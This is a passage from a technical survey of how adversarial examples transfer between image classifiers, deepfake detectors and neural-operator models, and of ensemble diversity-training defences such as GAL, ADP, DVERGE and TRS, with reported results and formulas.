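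For each pair of models, the researchers took 1,000 images that both classified correctly. They built examples on one model with three standard attacks and reported the highest of the three transfer rates. On CIFAR10 the perturbation budget was about 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. These are the results for the largest model in each group:

| Built on | Tested on ViT-L-16 | Tested on BiT-101x3 | Tested on ResNet-164 |
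| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 89.6% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| BiT-101x3 | 13.7% | 100.0% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-164 | 5.0% | 11.2% | 85.7% |

Where the surrogate and the target have the same name, the target is a second copy, trained separately. A defender who replaces a model with a newly trained copy can therefore expect most old adversarial examples to keep working. The transformer and BiT copies probably started from the same pretrained weights, which would make them more alike than two networks trained from scratch. But the conventional ResNets were almost as vulnerable, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, 71% and 79% of the examples still fooled their copies.

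Transfer also depends on direction. The transformer's examples fooled the BiT model 44.7% of the time, and the BiT model's examples fooled the transformer 13.7% of the time. Gradient alignment can't explain this difference, because the angle between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate. Something else must differ, such as how close the images lie to each target's decision boundary or how far the attack overfits each surrogate.

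On ImageNet, with twice the budget, the three groups were less distinct. Examples from a ResNet-152 fooled the smaller BiT model 54.1% of the time, while examples transferred between two BiT models of different sizes succeeded only 24.9% and 28.0% of the time in the two directions. Input size also mattered. Examples built on a 12-layer transformer fooled a 24-layer one 89.1% of the time when both took images of the same size, but only 39.6% when the deeper one took larger images. Some of that drop may come from resizing, which blurs a fine perturbation.

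Mahmood and colleagues used these low rates to build a defence, a randomised ensemble in which the largest transformer and the largest BiT model each handle half the queries. On ImageNet, examples built on the transformer fool it every time and fool the BiT model 26.3% of the time, so their average success rate against the ensemble is (100 + 26.3)/2 = 63.15%. This might suggest that the ensemble has a robust accuracy of about 37%.

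The researchers pointed out that this calculation wrongly assumes an attacker works on one model at a time. They wrote an attack that adds the two models' gradients, with extra weight on the parts of the image that the transformer attends to. It succeeded against the ensemble 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. Even when attacks on each model rarely transfer to the other, the two models can share many adversarial examples that attacking either one alone would not find.

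Without the weights, attackers did much worse. Against an attack that could send 10,000 queries per image, the mixed ensemble's robust accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 points on CIFAR10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of this gain may disappear if an attacker averages over more queries, because the attack adjusts the image after each answer and the ensemble's random draw makes the answers inconsistent. A harder test gave the attacker all of CIFAR10's training images, labelled by the ensemble, and a pretrained transformer to train on them as a surrogate. The ensemble then classified only 57% of images correctly, though this was still 26.2 points more than a single model.

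### Eighteen models of four types

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, suspected that transfer looked high in the literature because most researchers had tested it only between convolutional networks. They ran 12 attacks, some of them specific to one kind of surrogate, and tested the results on 18 ImageNet models. These included convolutional networks, transformers, spiking networks and dynamic networks. The spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, were converted from trained convolutional networks. The dynamic networks first process a small version of the image, then zoom in on parts of it if their confidence is low.

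The perturbation budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale. The researchers took the images that fooled the surrogate and reported the share that the target also misclassified. They had checked that the seven surrogates classified the original images correctly, but not that every target did, so mistakes a weak target would have made without the attack raise its share.

| Built on | Tested on | Plain PGD | Best attack tried |
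| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 49.0% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 12.2% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 57.6% | 95.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 10.2% | 51.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Spiking ResNet-34 | 57.3% | 87.7% |

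Attacks built on a transformer fooled a ResNet-50 on 10% to 51% of images, depending on the method. Attacks built on the ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 at most 13.4% of the time. The transformer was also the more useful surrogate in Mahmood's experiments.

The spiking network descends from a convolutional network, yet the transformer's PGD examples fooled it nearly six times as often as they fooled the ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues think that spiking units are fragile, because a tiny change in the input can greatly alter their output. This is a likelier explanation than similarity to the surrogate. Adding an unusual architecture to a model pool may therefore give the attacker an easier target.

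Even the ranking of the attacks changed with the target. Of two attacks designed for networks like ResNet-50, one worked better against convolutional and spiking targets and the other against transformers. Between transformers, patch size (the size of the pieces into which the model cuts the image) mattered more than model size, and transfer was very high when the patch sizes matched. This agrees with Hwang and colleagues' finding about the layer that first processes the pixels. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, transfer was close to zero for most models and methods.

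Some adversarial examples fooled all 18 models tested, including the surrogate, although the paper's abstract states that no single example transfers to all the popular models. The share that did so was below 1% for most attacks but reached 5.56% for the best attack on ViT-B/16. That attack's examples fooled 9.4 of the 18 models on average, and 36.6% of them fooled an ensemble that averaged all the models' outputs. Plain PGD examples fooled between 2.4 and 5.5 models on average. If a defender switched among these 18 models, about one image in eighteen from the strongest attack would fool whichever model answered.

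Even very crude changes may transfer between convolutional networks. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) altered images with a single filter that has nine adjustable numbers, and report success rates between 30% and 80% on different networks. They report that the filters transfer well among the three convolutional networks they tried, and suggest that nine numbers can encode little that is specific to one model. But the filters can distort an image more than the usual perturbation limits allow, and the comparison included no transformers.

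### Sixty deepfake detectors

In the studies so far, models that differed in architecture often also differed in pretraining and training data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* describes an experiment designed to separate these factors. A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as real or manipulated, and the attacker wants a manipulated picture to pass as real.

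The researchers built 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six backbone networks, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three backbones are convolutional (ResNet34, EfficientNet-B4 and Xception) and three are transformers (Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S). They pretrained each backbone on either ImageNet or face recognition, then trained it on swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four together.

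The study used each of 60 detectors as a surrogate to alter 2,000 manipulated test images, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and tested the results on the other 59. This gives 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each of two attacks. Success here means the same as the transfer rate defined earlier, since it counts only images that the target had recognised as fake before they were altered. The first attack, AutoAttack, is a standard suite for testing robustness. The second, CW-EOT, looks for a perturbation that still works after small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. Both attacks succeeded more than 99.7% of the time on average against the surrogates themselves, so failures on other detectors can be attributed to poor transfer.

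The researchers measured the effect of sharing a backbone by holding everything else fixed. For example, one group might pair all surrogates that had ImageNet pretraining and training on swapped faces with all targets that had face-recognition pretraining and training on edited faces. Within each group, they compared the average success of pairs with the same backbone to that of pairs with different backbones. They averaged the differences over 90 groups, then did the same for the other factors. The table gives the increase in success in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

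| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Architecture family | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

The last row leaves out pairs with the same backbone, so it measures what two different convolutional networks, or two different transformers, have in common. All eight effects stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

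The small numbers in that last row matter most when assembling a pool. Pairing a convolutional network with a transformer instead of another convolutional network lowers transfer by about 4 points under one attack and 7 under the other. Changing the pretraining lowers it by 9 and 21 points, respectively. Under CW-EOT, using different training data also lowers transfer more than using a different backbone.

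Shared weights can't fully explain the pretraining effect, because most of the pairs behind that estimate have different backbones, and a ResNet34 and a Swin-T can't start from the same weights. Such pairs can share only their pretraining images and task. The researchers conclude that later training does not erase the sensitivities a network acquires in pretraining. Public pretrained models are therefore useful to an attacker, who can build a surrogate on the one the defender probably started from.

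Earlier results from Mahmood and colleagues only partly fit this. On CIFAR10, adversarial examples made on their transformer fooled the BiT model, which shared the transformer's pretraining, three times as often as they fooled the conventional ResNet. On ImageNet this difference disappeared, perhaps because all the models were already trained on many of the same images.

It is less clear why a different factor matters more for each attack. The researchers suggest that a shared backbone gives two detectors similar decision boundaries close to the image, that shared data gives them similar fragile features, and that each attack exploits one of these more than the other. They did not measure gradients or features to check this. CW-EOT must also find a perturbation that survives rotation and noise, which should discard whatever depends on the surrogate's fine details. If these details are most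 of what a shared backbone gives two detectors in common, that would explain why sharing a backbone has a smaller effect under CW-EOT.

The researchers trained each combination only once, so two detectors with the same backbone always differ in pretraining or training data, and the study didn't measure how well examples transfer to a retrained copy. In 40 of the 90 groups used for the backbone estimate, the two detectors had the same kind of pretraining and so probably started from identical weights, which may have raised the estimate. The detectors were also weak. On average, they ranked a fake above a real face 75% of the time on manipulations of every kind and 63% of the time on pictures from another collection. Many of the fakes they caught may have been detected by a narrow margin, which a small perturbation could reverse.

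### Surrogates with some robustness of their own

Attackers can also choose how to train the surrogate. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) studied this with targeted attacks, in which the target must give one particular wrong label. The ResNet-50 surrogates differed only in their adversarial training budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the training perturbations. The smallest budget in the table, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changes each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level, while the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 levels.

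| Surrogate's training budget | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 39.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 68.9% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B4, which are convolutional, the best surrogate had an adversarial training budget of 0.1, while the two transformers were most vulnerable to somewhat more robust surrogates. Success fell again past a budget of 1. Examples from an ordinary surrogate did not transfer to targets that had themselves undergone adversarial training, but success against these targets rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

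To explain this, Springer and colleagues altered one image until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a very different image, then checked whether the target's did too. The cosine similarity between the ViT's responses to the two images was 0.07 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.21 with a slightly robust one and 0.09 with a very robust one. The researchers conclude that a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network they tried, while two ordinary networks may share few. A very robust network does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on, so an attack built on it does not alter those features.

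CLIP, in the last column, learned to match images with short written descriptions, and it classifies a picture by choosing the label whose text fits best. Adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 trained only on labelled photographs pushed CLIP to a chosen label 26.7% of the time, which suggests that a different training objective gives limited protection. This figure is not an estimate of the rate against a closed image-and-text model. CLIP's weights are public and the attack on it used a plain list of labels, while the operator of a closed model may use an encoder that nobody outside has seen and may process pictures before they reach the model.

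Awad and colleagues tested the same idea in 2025 with untargeted attacks and more architectures. They adversarially trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers and paired each with an ordinary version, but their transfer test used only four as surrogates and eight as targets. The average accuracies given earlier are hard to compare across targets because the ordinary targets classified 78.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 64.3% for the adversarially trained ones. The lowest transfer rate consistent with their figures can be calculated from the ratio of accuracy after the attack to accuracy before it.

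| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | at least 58% | at least 25% |
| Adversarially trained | at least 66% | at least 80% |

However, when the surrogate was a smaller model from the same family as the target, the ordinary version often worked better than the adversarially trained one. Examples from an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced the accuracy of the much larger EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4%, while those from an adversarially trained B0 reduced it to 22.9%. The same happened with a pair of DenseNets and a pair of vision transformers. So a robust surrogate is the better choice unless the attacker knows the target's design, in which case an ordinary model with a similar design works best.

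The 80% figure overstates the weakness of adversarial training, because these networks had trained against changes of 2 on the 0–255 scale and the attack used 16. Direct PGD attacks with a budget of only 5 reduced the eight targets' accuracy to between 6% and 13%. At 16 the targets had hardly any robustness left, so the result doesn't show how well examples from robust models transfer within the training budget of 2.

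### Models of a heat exchanger

Transfer can also fail almost completely, as a case outside image classification shows. A neural operator is a network that replaces a slow physical simulation by predicting a whole field of values inside a system from the conditions at its edges. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of neural operator on a heat exchanger of the sort studied for nuclear reactors. Each predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 places from 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. All four were about equally accurate, with errors between 1.3% and 1.5%.

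The attacker could change one input, within its normal physical range, and succeeded if the prediction's error exceeded 30%. When the researchers replayed attacks that had succeeded against S-DeepONet, one of the four models, 83% worked on it again, but only 2% to 6% worked on the other three.

Part of the reason lies in how each network spreads its sensitivity over the inputs. If $s_i$ is the size of the change in the output when input $i$ moves slightly, the effective number of sensitive inputs is

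$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i s_i\big)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

If only two inputs matter, and matter equally, this measure is (1 + 1)²/(1² + 1²) = 2. It was about 1 for one network, 4 for S-DeepONet and 32 for each of the other two. S-DeepONet reads the heat flux point by point along the wall and is very sensitive to the last few values, which hardly affect some of the other networks. An image attack under the $\ell_\infty$ norm changes every pixel and does damage if the two models respond in the same direction to somewhat more than half of those changes. An attack on one input works only if the target is sensitive to that input in the same direction.

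However, 79% of the successful single-input attacks on S-DeepONet changed the fluid's speed or temperature, which were also the inputs that worked against the other three networks. The low transfer rates must therefore also have another explanation, which is that those three networks were hard to attack by changing a single input. Even changes chosen specifically for them took the error past 30% in only 9% to 25% of cases. As with images, the transfer rate depends on how vulnerable the target is as well as how closely it resembles the surrogate.

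### One surrogate or the best of many

All these rates describe a single surrogate. The deepfake study also measured attacks that use many. Averaged over every surrogate other than the target itself, AutoAttack's examples succeeded 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT's 19.52%. These are about the success rates an attacker can expect from picking a detector at random, building one altered picture on it and submitting that picture once.

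The researchers then asked, for each picture, whether any of the altered versions fooled the target. In the notation used earlier, with $S$ the set of permitted surrogates, $A$ the two attacks and $\delta_{s,a}$ the perturbation that attack $a$ builds on surrogate $s$, this is

$$\frac{|\{x : f_t(x)=y,\; f_t(x+\delta_{s,a}) \ne y \text{ for some } s\in S,\, a\in A\}|}{|\{x : f_t(x)=y\}|}.$$

The figure averaged 96.37% when every other detector could serve as a surrogate, and it was at least 63% for every target. The average fell to 64.48% in a stricter version that excluded any surrogate that had the target's backbone or had been trained on all of the target's manipulated training images. CW-EOT alone reached 62.59% and AutoAttack alone 29.71%, so under these conditions AutoAttack added little, and the variety of surrogates accounted for most of the transfer.

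Weak surrogates can fool a target more often together than any one of them does alone. Suppose an attacker uses each of three surrogates to alter the same ten pictures, and each surrogate's versions fool the target on two of them. The average success rate is 20%. If the surrogates succeed on different pictures, at least one version of six pictures fools the target, so the combined rate is 60%. If they all succeed on the same two, the combined rate stays at 20%. A defender can't tell from the average which case applies, because it is the same in both.

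For a single submission, 64.48% is an upper bound, not an expected success rate, because choosing the right version of each picture requires the target's own answers. In the strict test, a target trained on one kind of manipulation leaves five backbones, two kinds of pretraining and three training sets to combine into surrogates. That makes 30 surrogates and, with two attacks, 60 altered versions of each picture. For a target trained on all four kinds, there are 80 versions. An attacker who sees no answers cannot know which versions will work, and could do better than the average only by guessing which surrogates resemble the target.

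The bound becomes the actual success rate if the attacker can submit every version and needs only one to pass. Someone trying to get a manipulated picture past an automatic filter may be able to do this, unless the service limits attempts or detects sixty near-identical uploads. With fewer attempts, the success rate would lie between the two figures, but the study doesn't report how quickly it rises with each attempt.

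The 64.48% figure covers only these surrogates and these two attacks, with each altered picture made from a single surrogate, so other attackers might do better. An attacker can build one example on several surrogates together, as Mahmood's group did with the two members of their ensemble, and might then need far fewer attempts. Half the surrogates allowed in the strict test had the target's kind of pretraining. Since shared pretraining added 21 points under CW-EOT, a target with private pretraining might have done better, but the study did not test this.

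The remaining third of the pictures resisted every dissimilar surrogate, which is useful to a defender. If sixty attempts each had a 5% chance and failed independently, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. The actual figure is much lower, so the attempts tend to fail on the same pictures. Barring close surrogates lowered the figure from 96% to 64%, so keeping the backbone and training data from attackers has a measurable benefit, though a much smaller one than the averages of 7% and 20% suggest. To measure how safe a model is from transfer, a defender should count the pictures that survive every surrogate an attacker could plausibly build, and state how many attempts that allows.

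## Training a set of models to fail on different inputs

The transfer rates so far came from models whose designers did not try to lower them. A defender who trains a pool of models can add a term to the training loss that penalises shared weaknesses. The four best-known methods are GAL, ADP, DVERGE and TRS. Researchers designed them for ensembles that average their members' outputs, but a moving-target defence could also rotate through the resulting models.

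A pool can be robust in two ways. Cross-model robustness means that each model resists attacks made on the others, so the transfer rate $T(i \to j)$ is low whenever $i$ and $j$ differ. Individual robustness means that each model resists attacks made on itself. A pool of three models has perfect cross-model robustness and no individual robustness if an attack on any one model always fools that model and never the other two. If the defender draws a model from this pool at random for each query, an example built on one model succeeds a third of the time. If the defender instead keeps one model in service for a month, an attacker who has its weights succeeds every time until the defender replaces that model.

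### Penalising aligned gradients

If two models' loss gradients point in different directions, a small step that harms one should do little to the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, turned this into a training objective for $N$ models:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(x,y) \;+\; \lambda \log\!\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big).$$

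The first part is the usual classification loss. The second is the gradient alignment loss (GAL), where $g_a$ is the gradient of model $a$'s loss with respect to the image. GAL is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two models' gradients, which is awkward to minimise directly by gradient descent. It gives the most weight to the most aligned pairs, so a pair with a cosine of 0.9 gets $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, times the weight of a pair at 0.1.

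The term requires a change to the network's activation function. The common ReLU activation outputs zero for every negative input, which leaves many zeros in the image gradient that training can't use to reduce the term. Kariyappa and Qureshi used a leaky version that keeps a small slope below zero. They also trained on noisy copies of the images so that the gradients would differ near each image as well as at the image itself.

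GAL was tested on ensembles of five networks against attackers who knew the architecture and training data and had trained five ordinary networks of their own. On CIFAR10, when attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a 0–1 scale (about 8 on the 0–255 scale), an ordinary ensemble of ResNet-20s was 8.6% accurate under the most damaging of five attacks. GAL raised this to 50.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. When the limit on pixel changes was tripled, GAL raised accuracy under attack only from 3.2% to 11.7%.

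Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed robustness only against transfer attacks. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) criticises GAL for not balancing the sizes of the members' gradients. GAL's cosine measure ignores size, so one member may have a much steeper loss than the others and remain easy to attack.

### Spreading out the wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, worked on the models' outputs instead. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), lets all the models agree on the right label but pushes them to disagree about which wrong labels come next. For each model, take the probabilities it gives to the wrong labels and scale that list of numbers to length 1. With these lists as the columns of a matrix $M$, training subtracts the following from the classification loss:

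$$\alpha\, H(\bar F) + \beta \log\det(M^\top M).$$

The determinant is the squared volume that the columns span. For two models it equals $1-c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine between their lists, so it is 0 when the models divide their remaining probability among the wrong labels in the same proportions and 1 when they put it on entirely different labels. $H(\bar F)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar F$, which rises as the probability spreads over more labels. Pang and colleagues proved that the determinant has no effect without the entropy term, because classification loss alone drives all the probability onto the right label, and the determinant depends only on how the models divide probability among the wrong ones.

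With three models and ten classes, the ideal solution divides the nine wrong labels equally among the models. For a picture of a dog, every model might give "dog" 0.7. One model would then give 0.1 each to car, frog and ship, and the other two would each give 0.1 to three of the remaining six labels. An attack that pushes the first model towards "ship" should then not push the others towards it.

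Pang and colleagues report that ADP adds only about 10% to training time and slightly lowers the ensemble's error on unaltered CIFAR10 images, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each network does a little worse on its own. Under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.02, accuracy rose from 6.6% to 30.4%. However, their PGD took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, which leaves little room to correct a step in the wrong direction.

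### Stronger attacks on the early ensembles

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two co-authors attacked thirteen published defences, designing each attack for the specific defence. They found that ADP was not robust, and chose a second ensemble from earlier work to see whether it would do any better. This ensemble gives every class a random string of zeros and ones and trains one network to predict each digit. One network might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, while another learns a different split. The ensemble answers with the class whose string is closest to the networks' outputs. Because each network learns a different task, the ensemble's designers hoped that adversarial examples would not transfer between them.

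The original evaluation had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5. That is impossible under a competent attack, because changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey. The code squashed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice when computing the loss, which made the gradients numerically unstable. After the attackers removed the squashing step and one logarithm and changed the loss function, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell below 20% at a budget of 0.031. The faulty attack was part of the reason networks trained on different tasks had seemed diverse.

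*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that if ADP reduces transfer, attacks built on a surrogate should fail. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *DVERGE*. They used separately trained ordinary ensembles to make 30 altered versions of each image, and counted an image as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, the ADP ensembles had 0% accuracy, the same as ordinary ones. Within an ADP ensemble, 60% to 70% of adversarial examples transferred between individual members. The members' disagreement over wrong labels on normal images evidently did not carry over to attacked images.

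GAL did better against the surrogates, reaching 39.8% accuracy with three models, but two of the three were still so similar that more than 80% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

### Separating the fragile features

Yang and colleagues' own method, DVERGE, builds on the account of predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed. It first finds out which such features a model uses. Take two training images, say a cat $x_s$ and a dog $x$. The method alters the cat within a small budget until a hidden layer of model $j$ responds to it almost as it does to the dog:

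$$x'_j = \arg\min_{z}\; \|h_j(z)-h_j(x)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $h_j$ is the output of that layer. The result still looks like a cat, but model $j$ should now treat it as a dog, so the alteration contains the fragile features by which model $j$ recognises dogs. Every other model then learns to call the picture a cat, by minimising

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{E}\big[L_i(x'_j,\,y_s)\big],$$

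where $y_s$ is the cat's label. For model $i$, those features now lead to the wrong answer, so it has to find others. The models take turns in each batch, and the hidden layer changes at random between passes through the data.

Unlike in adversarial training, each model learns only from attacks on the other models, so it can keep fragile features that the others don't use. Keeping these features preserves accuracy on normal images but leaves the model open to direct attack.

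In a pool of three, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one model also fooled another. Larger pools were less predictable. In a pool of five trained with a budget of 0.07, 79% of one model's examples fooled one of the others, while most other pairs transferred less than before. Yang and colleagues could not explain this, and used a budget of 0.05 for their larger pools. A defender should therefore check every pair, because the average transfer rate can be low even when the rate between two of the models is high.

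Matching deeper hidden layers lowered transfer between models more, while matching earlier ones made each model harder to attack directly. Choosing the layer at random gave some of both benefits.

The following results are for ensembles of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR10. The transfer column uses the strict 30-version rule.

| Training | Unaltered images | Transfer attack, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 | Training time |
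| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 1 hour |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 2 hours |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 7.5 hours |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% | 11.5 hours |

At a perturbation budget of 0.03, an example built on one DVERGE model almost never fools another, but an attacker with access to all three models can reduce the ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%. Adversarial training held up much better against that attack and also against transfer, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than 16 points, compared with less than 3 for DVERGE.

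The transfer figures also depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence. When Yang and colleagues trained the surrogates with the same method as the target, accuracy at 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8% for DVERGE and from 39.8% to 13.8% for GAL. An ensemble of eight DVERGE models did better than one of three, but its accuracy still fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender should plan on the lower figures.

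With eight models, combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave 85.0% accuracy on unaltered images, against 79.4% for adversarial training alone. Accuracy was slightly higher under transfer attacks with perturbations of 0.03 (76.8% against 74.9%), but lower under white-box attack (40.8% against 48.9%). Yang and colleagues suggest that networks of a fixed size that use capacity for diverse fragile features have less left for robust ones.

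### Why the loss surface must also be smooth

*TRS* (2021) explains mathematically why separating the gradients is not enough. It considers a targeted attack on model $F$ and asks how often the same perturbation also moves model $G$ to the attacker's chosen label. If the perturbation has Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$, the probability is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\;\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2\;},$$

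provided the bottom line is positive. $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on normal images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's label before the attack. $B$ is the largest gradient size and $\bar S$ the highest cosine between the two gradients at any input. The roughness $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can turn: between two images a distance $d$ apart, it changes by at most $\beta d$. In words, transfer is rare if both models are accurate and start far from the attacker's label, and if their gradients are small, poorly aligned and slow to change.

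Suppose the two average losses add up to 0.2, with $\ell_{\min}=5$, $\epsilon=1$, $B=2$ and $\beta=0.2$. If the gradients are identical, the bound is $0.2/(5-4-0.2)$, or 25%. If they are perpendicular everywhere, it drops to 14%. With perpendicular gradients and $\beta=1$, it rises to 34%, and at $\beta=2$ the denominator is negative, so there is no guarantee. If $\beta$ stays at 0.2 and the gradient size is halved, the bound is 7% even for identical gradients.

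Two decision boundaries can be perpendicular almost everywhere and still lie close together. For example, two zigzag boundaries can run side by side with one shifted by half a tooth, so that wherever one rises at 45 degrees, the other falls at 45 degrees. They are never further apart than the height of a tooth, so an attack that carries an image well past one boundary also crosses the other. Smaller teeth bring the boundaries closer together without changing the angles. Smoothness rules this out because a gradient that turns slowly can't produce small teeth. Misalignment at one point then gives some information about the whole region within the perturbation budget.

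Even if both models are perfectly smooth, an attacker can make progress against both by stepping in a direction between their gradients. This is why the bound contains a square root, which equals the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, a step halfway between them makes 71% as much progress against each model as an equally long step along that model's own gradient. If the models are also linear and their boundaries are equally distant, fooling both takes a perturbation only 41% longer than fooling one.

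*TRS* also gives a lower bound of the form $C-k\sqrt{1-\underline S}$, where $\underline S$ is the lowest cosine between the models' gradients at any input. Well-aligned gradients therefore guarantee some transfer, though this bound is also weaker for less smooth models. Both bounds use extreme values over all inputs, which nobody can compute for a large network. They are therefore more useful for choosing a training loss than for certifying a pool of models.

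For each pair of models, the resulting loss term is

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(g_F,g_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le r}\Big(\|\nabla L_F(\hat x)\|_2+\|\nabla L_G(\hat x)\|_2\Big).$$

Unlike GAL, the first part uses the absolute value of the cosine. GAL rewards opposite gradients, which in the researchers' view makes the models contradict each other rather than just differ. The second part searches within radius $r$ of each image for the point where the gradients are largest and reduces them there, which in practice smooths the loss.

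Removing parts of this loss shows what each contributes. These are white-box accuracies on CIFAR10, with the budget in the column heading:

| Training | One-step attack, 0.02 | 50-step PGD, 0.01 | 50-step PGD, 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Cosine term only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine term, and small gradients at the image itself | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
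| Full TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

With the cosine term alone, the ensemble did better than full TRS under the one-step attack but had no robustness under PGD. ADP scored 0.1% at a budget of 0.02, whereas Pang and colleagues had measured 30.4% using ten steps. Yang and colleagues got 0.4% when they retested ADP, so the weakness doesn't depend on one group's implementation. DVERGE passed a harder check, losing at most 1.2 points when the number of white-box attack steps rose from 50 to 1,000.

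TRS has the best PGD results in the table, but its designers ran the comparison and may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods. They describe the loss of accuracy on unaltered images as negligible. TRS also reduced transfer between the models in the set, although each model, like those trained with DVERGE, remained vulnerable on its own at larger budgets.

Dissimilar gradients can also make an evaluation of a randomised ensemble misleading. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) points out that PGD on such an ensemble follows a weighted sum of the members' gradients. If the gradients cancel, the attack stalls even when an adversarial example exists.

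More recent work mostly refines these ideas. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes methods that train against publicly available models, and others that save time by using weaker attacks and encouraging diversity in the hidden layers. Differences in hidden layers don't necessarily reduce transfer, so the hidden-layer approach needs to be checked against actual attacks. *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds compact ensembles and tests four diversity objectives, including ADP, GAL and DVERGE. With a ResNet-18, the results differed by less than 2 points on every measure. These objectives were much further apart in the earlier tests, so most of the robustness probably came from the rest of the method.

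### Cheaper sources of difference

Diversity training can take ten times as long as ordinary training, so a defender may prefer models that differ for other reasons. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* claims that different structures, initial weights and training methods can significantly improve diversity, but measurements give this mixed support.

Changing only the random seed adds very little protection against transfer attacks. Yang and colleagues tested ordinary ensembles, whose networks differed only in their seeds, and transfer attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.03 reduced accuracy to 0% whether the ensemble had three members or eight.

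An ensemble of different convolutional architectures resists transfer attacks only slightly better than one that repeats a single architecture. Kariyappa and Qureshi built an ensemble from two ResNets of different depths and three plainer convolutional networks. Without GAL, it kept 10.6% accuracy under the most damaging transfer attack, compared with 8.6% for five ResNet-20s. The attacker's surrogates had the same mixture of architectures, so an attacker who guessed the mixture wrongly might have done worse. Adding GAL raised the mixed ensemble's accuracy under attack to 42.4% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 1.5 points, compared with a drop of 4.9 points for the ResNet-20s.

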